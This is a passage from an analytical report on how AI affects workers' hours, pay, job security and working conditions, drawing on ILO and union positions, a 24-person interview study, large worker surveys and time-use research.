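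The same calculation suggests that the harm would be smaller if the labour shortages that the Nordic employers predict arrive. Workers would then have better alternatives, and an employer who demanded too much would lose staff.

Complaints that technology reduces workers' discretion predate AI. Harry Braverman argued in 1974 that managers use machinery to separate the planning of work from its execution, which makes skilled labour cheaper and easier to control. Delivery apps are the current example. Kleshcheva explains in *How AI is already reshaping working conditions* that penalties, speed bonuses and priority in receiving orders push couriers to take risks to protect their income, although platforms do not tell them to break safety rules. At the webinar Kleshcheva describes, Evelyn Astor of the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) warned that, without regulation, AI could deepen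 such risks. Elsewhere, automated systems assign shifts, set pay or end contracts, and workers have few opportunities to appeal.

Finally, unions doubt that workers will receive much of the money AI generates. Christy Hoffman, who leads UNI Global Union, a federation of service unions, told a webinar covered in Eco-Business' *Give workers a say in AI rollout, says union head* that AI will be "supercharging the concentration of wealth and power" unless workers share in the gains. Her colleague Ben Richards said that wherever the union speaks to people who label data and moderate content for AI companies, they describe extreme pressure, constant monitoring, low wages and harm to their mental health.

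These examples show that serious harm happens, but not how common it is. Couriers and content moderators work under closer control than most workers, and unions hear most from people with grievances. In a European Commission (2025) survey of more than 70,000 people, workers reported that AI had, on the whole, made their work easier. However, the causal argument can hold even if workers like using AI. For example, an office worker may like a drafting tool and still find a year later that the quota has gone up.

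The unions also think that harm is avoidable. *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (2025), a resolution of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), states that whether AI is good or bad for workers depends on how employers use it and who controls it. The unions are pessimistic about what employers will do if nobody constrains them.

### The outcome depends on institutions

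This conditional claim is central to *A moment of choice*, Houngbo's 2026 report for the ILO, which draws on two earlier technological changes. The industrial revolution eventually raised living standards, but in its early phases people lost their jobs, worked longer and harder, and saw their wages stagnate. Information technology made firms more efficient but also contributed to a polarised labour market and to new forms of outsourcing, often with weaker protection for workers. Houngbo argues that in both cases productivity gains led to broad social progress only over time, with the support of labour institutions, social protection, trade union action and collective bargaining. He concludes that outcomes depend on policies and institutions, not on technology alone.

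Houngbo argues that the same AI capability can often have opposite effects on jobs. A tool that speeds up a task can shorten the working day or raise the output that managers expect. Software recommendations can inform a professional's judgement or replace it with a prescribed procedure. Automating routine tasks can give juniors more time to learn or remove the tasks they learn from. Houngbo thinks consulting workers makes the better result more likely, partly because they know things about the job that managers and software suppliers don't. He also expects employers to benefit, since many buy ready-made systems without fully understanding them.

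Almost everybody can accept this. The ITUC also says the outcomes are "not predetermined", according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Trade union rights are key to technological transformation, ITUC insists*, and Tan praised Houngbo's emphasis on dialogue. But employers and unions want different institutions. The Nordic confederations want flexible talks within each company and no new regulation. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament’s INL on AI at work* (2025) urged the Parliament to reject proposed legislation, arguing that the EU already had a comprehensive framework. The ETUC wants a new directive that would let workers challenge and overturn decisions made with AI.

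Such wide agreement suggests that the claim may fit any outcome. If AI improves jobs in Denmark, a supporter can say that Danish institutions were strong, and if it makes them worse, that they were not strong enough for AI. No evidence could refute the claim in that form, so a researcher who wanted to test it would have to rate the institutions before seeing what happened to the jobs.

Houngbo expects risks to fall more heavily on vulnerable workers where representation and protections are weak. He also expects fairer results and better productivity where workers are "meaningfully involved" in the design and deployment of AI. Suppose that, compared with similar offices without AI, a new tool adds 1.0 hour to the working week in offices where managers chose it alone, but only 0.2 hours where staff helped to choose it. That gap of 0.8 hours would support the second prediction. If the tool added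 0.9 hours in both, consultation would have made no difference, which would count against it.

The first result would also partly support the unions, because hours rose in both groups. Institutions can considerably change the size of an effect without changing its direction. Houngbo's claim that technology does not determine outcomes would be stronger if researchers found the same tool improving jobs in one setting and harming them in another.

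Such a comparison could mislead, because firms that consult their staff are probably better employers in other ways and might have introduced AI more gently anyway. A researcher would also have to define "meaningfully" beforehand, for instance as a right to see how the system works and to negotiate over targets before the employer starts using it. Otherwise, a supporter could always say that a disappointing consultation was not a meaningful one. There may also be few cases to study, since Houngbo himself reports that national and sectoral dialogue on AI is rare and mostly European.

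His historical argument is harder to test. Unions, labour laws and social insurance spread as countries were becoming richer, so prosperity may have produced some of these institutions as well as resulting from them. Two earlier technologies are also too few to support a confident generalisation. The history does show fairly clearly that productivity can rise for decades before most workers benefit, which weakens the view that AI will improve jobs automatically.

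### Paid work may become scarce

Acemoglu and colleagues point out that OpenAI defines its goal, artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If such systems become cheap, employers will have much less reason to hire people, and the conditions in the remaining jobs may matter less than how people without jobs get an income.

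Several forecasts point in this direction, though they differ in how much work they expect to disappear and how bad that would be:

- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.
- Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, predicted a three-day week and more single-income households, as Fortune reported in October 2026. He expects employers to find it difficult to hire, so he has in mind people who can afford to work less.
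- Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, defends a claim about one workplace. He said that if he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers today, he would regretfully choose current AI systems over 20 staff with doctorates or on their way to one. He is not certain that he is right, and he worries about the people who learn by doing that work.

Tabarrok argues that a scarcity of jobs and an increase in leisure can be the same amount of work shared out differently, and that society chooses how to share it. Average weekly hours are 24 per person whether 60% of people work 40 hours and the rest have no job, or everyone works three eight-hour days. This is correct about hours but leaves out pay. For workers to earn as much in 24 hours as they did in 40, their hourly pay would have to rise by two-thirds. The ILO's indicators would also show the first case as mass unemployment,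 but might show no deficit in the second unless people wanted more hours, in which case statisticians could count them as underemployed.

The philosopher Stephen Cave gives a more fundamental reason to put job quality second. Lichtenberg reports that Cave calls it a "presentist fallacy" to treat current jobs as the best benchmark for meaningful human activity, since most of them have existed for only a few decades. On this view, someone who worries about the quality of office jobs may be trying to improve something people would be better off without. The economist Dambisa Moyo is less comfortable with the prospect of doing without such jobs and points to the many countries where large numbers of young men already have nothing to do.

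The ILO argues that AI will mostly change jobs. In *Ensuring decent work in the age of artificial intelligence*, Houngbo responds to talk of a "jobs apocalypse" by citing the ILO's exposure index, which puts only 3.3% of jobs at high risk of automation. In his report to the Conference, he adds that earlier technologies often created jobs nobody had foreseen. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* similarly predicts that AI will take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

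This argument works well against the claim that mass unemployment has already begun, but less well against forecasts about more capable systems. The 3.3% figure is based on judgements from 2025 and excludes robots. Houngbo also says that AI agents may have "more profound implications for jobs" because they affect whole business processes. His historical argument has a similar weakness. People who lost routine jobs in the past could often move into non-routine mental work, which earlier automation did not affect, but he stresses that AI does affect it.

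Whether jobs disappear also depends on demand, as Houngbo notes. If AI raises output per worker by 50% and sales grow by 20%, an industry needs a fifth fewer workers (1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8). If sales grow by 60%, it needs more workers. The exposure index does not measure sales, so it cannot show whether an industry will lose or gain jobs.

Job quality would still matter even if work became scarce. People with few alternatives accept worse pay and harder conditions, so as jobs became harder to find, the remaining ones would probably get worse long before they became rare.

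### Where the views part

Some of these views could be right about different people. One hospital might use AI to relieve its doctors of paperwork and tighten its porters' schedules, while hiring fewer junior administrators. The views conflict over what will usually happen to a given group of workers, or what a government should do about it.

| Point of disagreement | What is in dispute | Evidence that would help |
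|---|---|---|
| Saved time | Whether it becomes shorter hours and an easier pace, or higher targets | Hours and workloads of the same people before and after they start using AI |
| Money | Whether productivity gains reach wages, and whether beginners gain at the expense of experts | Pay at firms that adopt AI, compared with their own earlier pay and with similar firms |
| Job security | Whether AI mainly changes tasks or removes jobs, especially junior ones | Hiring and dismissals by age and occupation |
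| Safety and strain | Whether the loss of dull and dangerous tasks outweighs added pressure and monitoring | Injury records and repeated surveys of workers' health |
| A say for workers | Whether existing law and company-level talks are enough | Results of similar tools in workplaces with and without strong consultation rights |
| The framework itself | Whether the ILO's elements cover what AI changes, and whether paid jobs are the right thing to assess | Studies of what workers value, though part of the question is a value judgement |

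## What workers expect of AI on six dimensions

Employers, unions and economists disagree about how AI will affect pay and job security, and about what will happen to the time it saves. Ghosh and colleagues asked 24 people similar questions about their own jobs. Their answers are forecasts, and two-thirds of the participants had little or no experience of AI at work, so the study can't settle the disagreement. But many participants gave specific reasons, which suggest where the general arguments might fail in a particular job.

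### The interviews

Eight of the participants worked in IT, mostly as software or machine learning engineers. Eight worked in restaurants and bars: four waiting staff, two floor leaders, a bartender and a cook. Eight were doctors, including two intensive care specialists, a general practitioner and a psychiatrist. Ghosh and colleagues found them through social media and word of mouth, and interviewed each one by video for an hour between January and April 2024.

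Participants first described their current job and how they felt about it on each of the six dimensions. They then imagined working with an AI of their own choice and answered the same questions about that future.

The workers could choose which AI system to imagine, so the three groups had different technologies in mind, and nobody had to consider a system their employer had picked. The IT workers mostly imagined assistants that planned schedules, summarised meetings or suggested code, and only one imagined an AI that developed software. Five of the restaurant and bar staff pictured robots. The doctors' systems also monitored patients or compared scans.

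| Dimension | IT workers | Restaurant and bar staff | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 5 shorter; 1 shorter only if the workload stays the same; 1 no change; 1 undecided | 6 no change; 1 shorter, with lower pay; 1 longer | 5 shorter; 3 no change, but less strenuous |
| Work-life balance | 4 better; 3 no change | 2 better; 6 no change | 5 better; 3 no change |
| Job security | 4 secure; 3 worse | 4 secure; 3 worse | 5 secure; 3 worse |
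| Growth opportunities | 8 plenty, including 2 who expect more than now | 5 no change; 3 fewer | 4 more; 3 no change; 1 fewer for non-specialists |
| Compensation | 3 higher; 1 no change; 2 unsure whether shorter hours should mean less pay; 1 lower | 1 higher; 5 no cut; 2 lower | 2 no change; 5 lower |
| Working conditions | 8 same culture, including 2 who expect more sophisticated facilities | 2 less stress; 4 no change; 2 loss of the human element | 8 less stress |

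Some entries add up to seven because Ghosh and colleagues do not report a clear answer from everyone.

### The reasons people gave

Workers' expectations about hours depended largely on what determines their hours now. Waiters work when customers want to eat, which an AI that takes orders does not change. Doctors' hours depend on a workload that is too large for their number, so most expected to work less if AI took over part of it. In IT, the work can expand to fill the time. One IT worker thought hours would fall only if the employer asked for no more output than before, and another expected to spend the saved time on new tasks.

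One restaurant worker expected shorter hours but was unhappy about it, because wages would fall too. Another expected longer hours, reasoning that an AI's mistakes would be more serious and widespread than a person's.

Views on work-life balance mostly followed views on hours. The restaurant and bar staff were already fairly content because their work ended with their shift. Six of them thought the balance depended on the type of job, not on what happened during a shift. Three doctors expected the same balance but a better quality of life. One, who was on call around the clock, hoped to use AI to check on patients quickly and get "some peace of mind at home". Checking from home could equally make it harder to stop working.

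The doctors were the most pessimistic about pay. Seven of the eight already felt underpaid for their training and hours. Three expected hospitals to recover the cost of AI from doctors' salaries, and two expected to lose income as patients turned to AI on their phones. An IT worker similarly thought that a company paying for both software and a person would spend less on the person. But a restaurant worker thought robots would be so expensive that he or she could ask for a raise and still cost less than they would.

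The doctors' prediction about salaries fits poorly with the shortage of doctors they described. A hospital that can't find enough doctors risks losing the ones it has if it cuts their pay, however much it has spent on software. The prediction is more plausible where a government pays doctors from a fixed budget. It is also more plausible if AI ends the shortage, and then job security would probably fall along with pay.

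Five of the restaurant and bar staff thought labour law and tips would protect their pay. In IT, three people expected to earn more because AI would make them more capable. A fourth said employers would have no reason to pay extra for using AI because everyone would have the same tools.

People who felt secure in their jobs tended to assume that humans would stay in charge. Four IT workers and four doctors expected to remain the "brain" of the partnership or saw AI as no threat. A fifth doctor relied on a government contract but expected job losses elsewhere. Of the three doctors who felt less secure, one thought general practice was vulnerable, one expected demand for doctors to fall, and one expected city hospitals that could afford AI to need fewer doctors and was considering a move to a rural area. Two restaurant workers thought AI could replace them because their work was manual and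 not mentally demanding.

The groups differed more clearly on growth opportunities. All the IT workers expected to keep learning because the demands of the job would keep changing, and five thought their job security depended on it. One doctor hoped AI would make medical knowledge cheaper and quicker to find. No restaurant or bar worker expected more opportunities. Five said they learned from dealing with customers, which AI would not change, and three thought AI might take their jobs.

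### How the answers became arrows

Ghosh and colleagues summarised each group's answers on each dimension with an arrow or a hyphen. An upward arrow means that most of the group expected improvement, or that positive expectations clearly dominated. A downward arrow means that most expected a decline, or that the group was split between no change and decline. They counted such a split as a risk because they took "no change" to imply an absence of concern. A hyphen means that most expected no change, or that the answers were evenly mixed.

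The table below compares some of the counts with the published direction. The two IT workers who wondered about a pay cut count as expecting worse pay, and the two who foresaw more sophisticated facilities count as expecting better conditions.

| Group and dimension | Better | No change | Worse | Published direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant and bar staff, hours | 0 | 6 | 2 | Worse |
| Restaurant and bar staff, growth | 0 | 5 | 3 | No change |
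| Restaurant and bar staff, job security | 0 | 4 | 3 | No change |
| IT workers, job security | 0 | 4 | 3 | No change |
| Doctors, job security | 0 | 5 | 3 | No change |
| Restaurant and bar staff, work-life balance | 2 | 6 | 0 | No change |
| IT workers, working conditions | 2 | 6 | 0 | Better |
| IT workers, compensation | 3 | 1 | 3 | Better |

The definitions of the downward arrow and the hyphen overlap. If six people expect no change and two expect a decline, the group qualifies for a downward arrow because it is split between the two views, and for a hyphen because most of it expects no change. Neither reading matches all the published results. If two pessimists out of eight are enough for a downward arrow, job security should have one in all three groups, and so should growth in restaurants and bars. If the more common view decides, restaurant hours should have a hyphen.

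The results reported for IT workers are also more favourable than the workers' answers. Their expectations of working conditions are split in the same way as the restaurant staff's expectations of work-life balance, but only the IT workers' result is marked with an upward arrow. As many IT workers feared or contemplated a pay cut as expected a rise, so the group seems evenly divided on pay.

The counts are a better guide than the arrows, especially for job security. Ghosh and colleagues write that participants "did not view AI as threatening their job security", but nine of the 24 expected it to get worse. *The Impact of AI on Perceived Job Decency and Meaningfulness*, an earlier paper on the same eight IT interviews, gives the same count of three out of eight but describes it as concern about job insecurity. The explanation for restaurant hours is also doubtful. Ghosh and colleagues attribute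 the expected decline to the burden of supervising and correcting AI, but only one participant said anything like this, and the other pessimist expected to work less.

### What 24 interviews can show

A fixed questionnaire would probably have missed the doctor who might leave the city because its hospitals can afford AI. But 24 interviews cannot show what AI does to hours or pay, and they are a poor guide to how common a view is. Three of the eight IT workers (37.5%) expect less security, but even if Ghosh and colleagues had chosen the eight at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all IT workers who expect this would run from about 9% to 76%.

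Differences between the groups are also uncertain. Five of the eight doctors expected shorter hours, compared with one of the eight restaurant workers. If the two occupations held the same views, random samples of this size would differ by at least this much about one time in eight, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The difference is more believable than the test result alone would make it, because the reasons people gave for it come from the work itself.

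Differences in pay expectations are harder to interpret. Waiters trusted labour law to protect their wages, while doctors didn't expect to keep theirs. This difference may be due to country rather than occupation, because six of the eight doctors lived in Asia and seven of the eight restaurant and bar staff lived in Europe. The sample also included only seven women and nobody over 46.

### Larger surveys of workers

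Large surveys are better at measuring how common a worry is, though the answer depends heavily on the question. For *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 1,533 employed people and jobseekers in the United States in June 2026. Young and Mendez report in *What workers are saying about AI* that only 6% of workers thought AI would replace their own job. In *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026) used a survey of about 1,300 US household heads and found that just over 10% were worried in December 2025 about losing their job because of AI. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

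These results are compatible. If every worker put their risk of losing their job at 20%, the average would be 20%, even though nobody thought they would probably lose it. A participant in Ghosh and colleagues' study could count as a pessimist by expecting the risk to rise only from 1% to 5%, because that would still reduce job security. Their count of nine pessimists out of 24 therefore does not conflict with Ipsos's 6%.

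Workers are much more pessimistic about other people's jobs than about their own. About 10% of Bracha and colleagues' respondents feared for their own job, while 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry. Both expectations could be right, because an industry can shrink while most of its workers keep their jobs. Two-thirds of the workers in the Ipsos survey expected AI to make work worse in general, but their answers are hard to interpret. Respondents had to choose between a future with fewer jobs and more pressure and one with less repetitive work and more help, so those who expected more pressure but no job losses had no obvious answer.

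Expectations also varied by education and occupation in the larger surveys. The advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative commissioned the Ipsos survey. Its report, *AI at Work* (2026), found that 46% of workers with a college degree expected AI to help them and improve their job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. This broadly fits how the IT workers and doctors differed from the restaurant staff. Bracha and colleagues found that 21% of workers in leisure services feared losing their job to AI, about twice the average. But worry also rose among their most educated respondents, from none of those with a doctorate in 2024 to 14% a year later.

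Bracha and colleagues asked workers who had some exposure to AI whether it made them more productive. Those who neither agreed nor disagreed had an estimated 21% chance of fearing for their job, compared with about 6% both for those who strongly agreed and for those who strongly disagreed. Bracha and colleagues suggest that the people in the middle have reason to worry because they use AI for some tasks without gaining much from it. Another possible explanation is that people who fear AI give it less credit.

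In the Ipsos survey, 51% of workers thought the gains from AI would go only or mostly to owners and executives, and 6% thought most or all would go to workers. This is close to the doctors' suspicion about hospital budgets, though it does not show that people expect a pay cut. Bracha and colleagues found some support for the IT workers who hoped for a raise. Workers who felt much more productive with AI were the most likely to say they would ask for one, but the estimated likelihood was only 14%, and few workers felt that much more productive.

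Surveys of single occupations are more comparable to the interviews but often less reliable. Among UK hospitality staff, 52% saw AI as a helpful tool and 40% as a threat to their role, according to Workplace Journal's *91% of hospitality staff say tech is improving work-life balance, data finds* (2026). Access Hospitality, which sells software to the industry, commissioned the survey. The 91% in the headline refers to technology in general, so it does not contradict the six restaurant and bar workers who expected AI to leave their work-life balance unchanged.

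Doctors in the United States also hope that AI will reduce strain, as the interviewed doctors do. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 of them in January and February 2026, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*. The AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* shows that seven in ten saw opportunities for AI to automate tasks that contribute to burnout, but 88% had at least mild concerns about losing skills. The interviewed doctors hardly raised that risk when they discussed growth. The AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* also lists revenue among the things doctors thought AI would help with. None of the eight interviewed doctors expected higher pay, though a medical practice can earn more without paying its employees more.

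CyberMaterial's *Web Devs Fear AI Job Displacement* reports that in a 2026 survey of web developers, 74% called AI tools integral to their work and 64% felt more productive, but job displacement topped their list of risks. The 7,258 developers chose to take part, and the survey's organiser, quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, warned that people who already use and care about AI were probably more likely to respond.

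Worry about AI's effect on jobs has also grown since Ghosh and colleagues held their interviews. The share of US adults who expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago*. The share of Bracha and colleagues' respondents who feared for their own job roughly doubled in one year. The engineers and doctors who felt safe in early 2024 because they expected to remain the "brain" might feel less safe now.

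## Whether AI shortens or lengthens working time

People who use generative AI at work report that it saves them roughly one and a half to two hours a week, but their recorded hours have hardly fallen. Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) note in *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, an ILO review, that workers in Denmark reported time savings of about 3%, while administrative records showed no detectable effect on hours within two years of ChatGPT's launch.

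How AI changes working time affects two elements of the ILO framework: decent working time, and combining work, family and personal life. One can change without the other, as when someone still works 40 hours a week but has less of a personal life because some of those hours have moved to the evening.

### How much time users say they save

In a national US survey in November 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked workers who had used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. A third said an hour or less, and a fifth said four hours or more. The estimated time saved averaged 5.4% of users' working hours, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). Across all workers, counting non-users as saving no time, the average was 1.4%.

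*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Suh and Oh asked how AI had changed the time each task took, and separated active working time from breaks and idle time. People who had used AI in the previous week saved an average of 3.8% of their active time, or 1.4% across the workforce. About half of these users reported almost no change, some saved more than 20%, and a few needed more time than before.

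A 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, so each percentage point is worth 24 minutes.

| Group | Share of time saved | Minutes in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| US users, November 2024 | 5.4% | 130 |
| Korean users, mid-2025 | 3.8% | 91 |
| All US workers, November 2024 | 1.4% | 34 |
| All Korean workers, mid-2025 | 1.4% | 34 |
| All US workers, early 2026 | 2.16% | 52 |

The last figure comes from a quarterly series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. They revised their 2024 results after changing the order of the questions, and the revised series starts at about 1.6%. Most of the growth since then seems to come from new users. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the share of workers who used AI in the previous week as 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 and 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The saving per user was therefore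 nearly the same in both quarters, at about 5.7% (1.6 ÷ 0.282) and 5.6% (2.2 ÷ 0.392).

This is surprising, because the tools improved a great deal in those two years. Perhaps newer users have jobs in which AI helps less. Also, the highest option on the questionnaire is "more than four hours", so someone whose time savings grew from five hours to ten would give the same answer both times.

### Why recorded hours barely change

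The American question does not measure whether anyone worked fewer hours. Someone who worked 40 hours but would have needed 42 without AI counts as having saved two hours, even if they have always worked 40 and now get more done.

Suh and Oh also asked users how their output had changed, and found almost no correlation with time saved (0.008). They conclude that workers take the gains mainly as leisure on the job, because the share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. In a 40-hour week that is 31 minutes, about a third of the 91 minutes saved, so "mainly" may be too strong. The rest presumably went to other tasks or a slightly shorter day.

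The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. People who saved a lot of time did not report bigger increases in output than people who saved little, but output could still have risen on average in both groups. If people guessed both figures, their errors would also push the correlation towards zero.

Still, half an hour of slack would help to explain why recorded hours have not fallen. The ILO counts such slack as time worked, so an employee who finishes a report early and reads the news until five o'clock has the same recorded hours as before. The employee does benefit, since Suh and Oh found that people who saved more time reported a larger rise in job satisfaction, even after accounting for changes in output.

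The benefit may not last once employers notice it. The Bank of Korea, where Suh and Oh work, has called for redesigned work processes and performance-based incentives to turn the saved time into output, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch*. Workers whose employers took this advice would probably have to spend the saved time on more work.

Some of the savings may also be smaller than people think. A Korean chamber of commerce poll of 3,000 employees, reported in *Generative AI cuts work hours by 17% on average* (2026), put the saving at 8.4 hours a week, more than five times Suh and Oh's estimate for users. Doctors' estimates are easier to check, because medical records software logs the time they spend in it. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the logs showed that doctors spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes, or just over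 an hour less in a five-day week. Most doctors, however, reported saving hours a week outside clinic time alone. The logged figure covered only the heaviest users, who would probably save the most.

### Longer days in exposed occupations

Time diaries suggest that AI may lengthen the working day. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, found that Americans in occupations more exposed to AI work longer and have less leisure. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which each respondent accounts once for the previous day in 15-minute steps. Their main sample has 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023 and excludes the technology sector to focus on people who use AI rather than build it.

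The diaries do not record who used AI, so Jiang and colleagues estimated how exposed each occupation was to AI. They selected the most-cited 1% of AI patents from each year, about 9,000 in all. They used an OpenAI language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how closely each patent's title and abstract matched the official description of an occupation's tasks. They added up the scores for five years of patents and ranked the occupations by percentile. Computer systems managers and management analysts rank near the top, and dancers, barbers and meat packers near the bottom.

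Jiang and colleagues found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI exposure is associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week and 1.55 fewer hours of leisure. When they controlled for fixed differences between occupations, the increase in work fell to 1.15 hours. They also compared 2022 with 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, using another team's measure of exposure to generative AI. In that comparison, the same increase in exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work.

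Over the full period, people mainly lost time away from screens, such as time spent relaxing, socialising and travelling. Exposure to AI also raised women's working hours more than men's. Jiang and colleagues describe this as narrowing a gap, since women usually do less paid work. But women also do more of the housework and childcare, so longer hours could make it harder for them to combine a job with a family.

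The increase after ChatGPT appeared only in occupations where people usually worked less than 45 hours a week. The ILO's indicator of excessive hours, which counts people above 48, could therefore miss much of it. (The sample from occupations with longer hours had only 925 diaries, so an increase there is hard to rule out.)

Jiang and colleagues also analysed 2.6 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. The same increase in exposure was associated with a work-life balance rating 0.025 points lower on a five-point scale. With so many reviews, even a difference this small is statistically significant, but it would hardly matter to anyone choosing a job.

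### Three reasons for longer hours

Jiang and colleagues explain their results with a standard economic model in which an employer pays for effort it cannot fully observe. In this model, AI might lead people to work longer for three reasons.

If AI makes an hour of work more valuable, employers and workers both have a reason to add hours. Jiang and colleagues had a language model classify each patent as complementing an occupation's work or substituting for it. When they subtracted substitution from complementarity, they found a larger effect, of 2.8 hours, so people worked longest where AI seemed most likely to help them.

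AI monitoring can let employers measure effort more accurately and tie rewards to it more closely. Jiang and colleagues compared working hours before and after the 2020 move to remote work in 65 occupations that people could do from home. Weekly hours rose by 2.2 more for employees in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure to AI surveillance than for those at the 25th. Self-employed people, who have no employer to monitor them, showed no such change, which is consistent with this explanation.

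Workers whose bargaining position gets them a good share of the gains can afford more leisure, which offsets the other two effects. In places and occupations where employers had many vacancies relative to staff, working time rose by 2.9 fewer hours, a difference about as large as the average effect. This is good evidence for the earlier argument that labour shortages would protect workers from employers who demand too much.

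### Whether AI caused the longer days

The estimate for ChatGPT is almost implausibly large. Even in late 2024, fewer than three in ten American workers used generative AI for their job in a given week. If the share of users was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations, and only users changed their hours, each user would have had to work 12.5 hours longer (3.75 ÷ 0.3) to produce the average effect. Colleagues who did not use AI might also have worked longer to keep up, but that seems unlikely to account for most of the effect.

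The estimate is also imprecise. It is based on 8,148 diaries, and the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 6.6 hours. The data cover only one year on each side of ChatGPT's release, which is too little to tell whether hours in exposed occupations were already rising. Offices were still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, so working habits may have changed for reasons other than AI. The effect was larger in states with more Google searches for ChatGPT, as would be expected if AI were the cause, but the difference between states is small enough that it could be due to chance.

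The ranking behind the estimates for 2004 to 2023 partly measures how far digital technology in general has entered an occupation, because the patents it uses include Microsoft's automatic completion of words in 2002 and Apple's touch gestures in 2013. Email and smartphones could have lengthened a management analyst's working day but would hardly have affected a barber's. Jiang and colleagues controlled for exposure to robots, routine work and offshoring, and found little sign that people were covering for dismissed colleagues, but these checks do not separate the effect of AI from that of other digital technology.

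Emory Business, from Jiang's university, describes the finding as the effect of moving to a job with high exposure. The diaries cannot show such an effect, because each person fills in only one. In the same article, Jiang suggests that the longer hours may be temporary. Electric light similarly let factory owners keep people at work after dark until laws shortened the working day.

*Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025), which used repeated surveys of the same German workers from 2000 to 2020, found a different result. The working week of those exposed to AI became about 30 minutes shorter, according to Naked Capitalism's *AI and Workers' Wellbeing* (2025). Germany's unions and works councils may have contributed to the reduction, as Houngbo's argument about institutions would suggest. But the data end before ChatGPT, so the study cannot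 show how generative AI affects hours.

Some workers do not want shorter hours. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, a cross-country study covering 2012 to 2019, links exposure to AI with slower growth in hours in occupations that make little use of computers, such as driving and personal services. A driver who wants more shifts than the employer offers counts as underemployed in the ILO's framework.

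### How the work expands

Diaries and surveys reveal little about how a time-saving tool could lengthen the working day. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied this at an American technology company with 200 employees. Ye, who described the research to Laura Counts of the university's business school, observed the staff for eight months and conducted more than 40 interviews.

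Employees took on tasks that someone else would once have done. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and worked on several things at once while AI ran in the background. They often did this without being asked. They enjoyed the momentum at the time, but on reflection some felt busier and less able to disconnect. Ye warns that employers may come to treat the extra effort as normal.

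A prompt at lunch takes less than a minute, so it would probably never appear in a time diary with 15-minute intervals. The Berkeley study can therefore show a loss of private life that the statistics on hours miss. However, Ye and Ranganathan had no comparison group, and their research is still in progress. People at a small technology company may also be unusually keen to experiment.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed per month. The company reached that goal, or very nearly did, in April 2026. Among the 802 developers studied, extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. Most of it came from doing more on each working day, and the number of changes each reviewer had to check roughly doubled.

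By one estimate, AI raised developers' output to about one and a half times its earlier level. If code changes were a fair measure of the whole job, developers could have done their old amount of work in 27 hours a week instead of 40. But the target was for output, so they were never offered a shorter week. Tim Walsh, who runs the accounting firm KPMG in the United States, also plans to use AI to increase output, and told Lichtenberg that with it "I can put more volume through my business".

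### Where AI has reduced working time

The best measurements of time saved come from medicine. An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, which the doctor then checks. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the records system than their colleagues for every eight scheduled hours. That is 2.8% of scheduled time, a little below the saving the Korean users reported.

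For a doctor's private life, the important question is whether the paperwork done at home shrinks, and here the results conflict:

- *Beyond human ears* cites a study of 45 clinicians whose work on records after hours fell by 29.3%.
- *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports less documentation after hours at several medical centres after 30 days, but without a comparison group.
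- *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* compared users with other clinicians. The typical time in the records system fell by 2.0 minutes per appointment for users and 0.4 for the others, but the time spent documenting after hours did not differ.

Doctors in the 30-day study also became more willing to say they could fit in extra patients if urgently needed. This is good for patients, but it could also turn the saved time into more work. The savings may also come in amounts too small to shorten a shift. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, the scribe cut documentation time by 28%, or only 73 seconds per patient.

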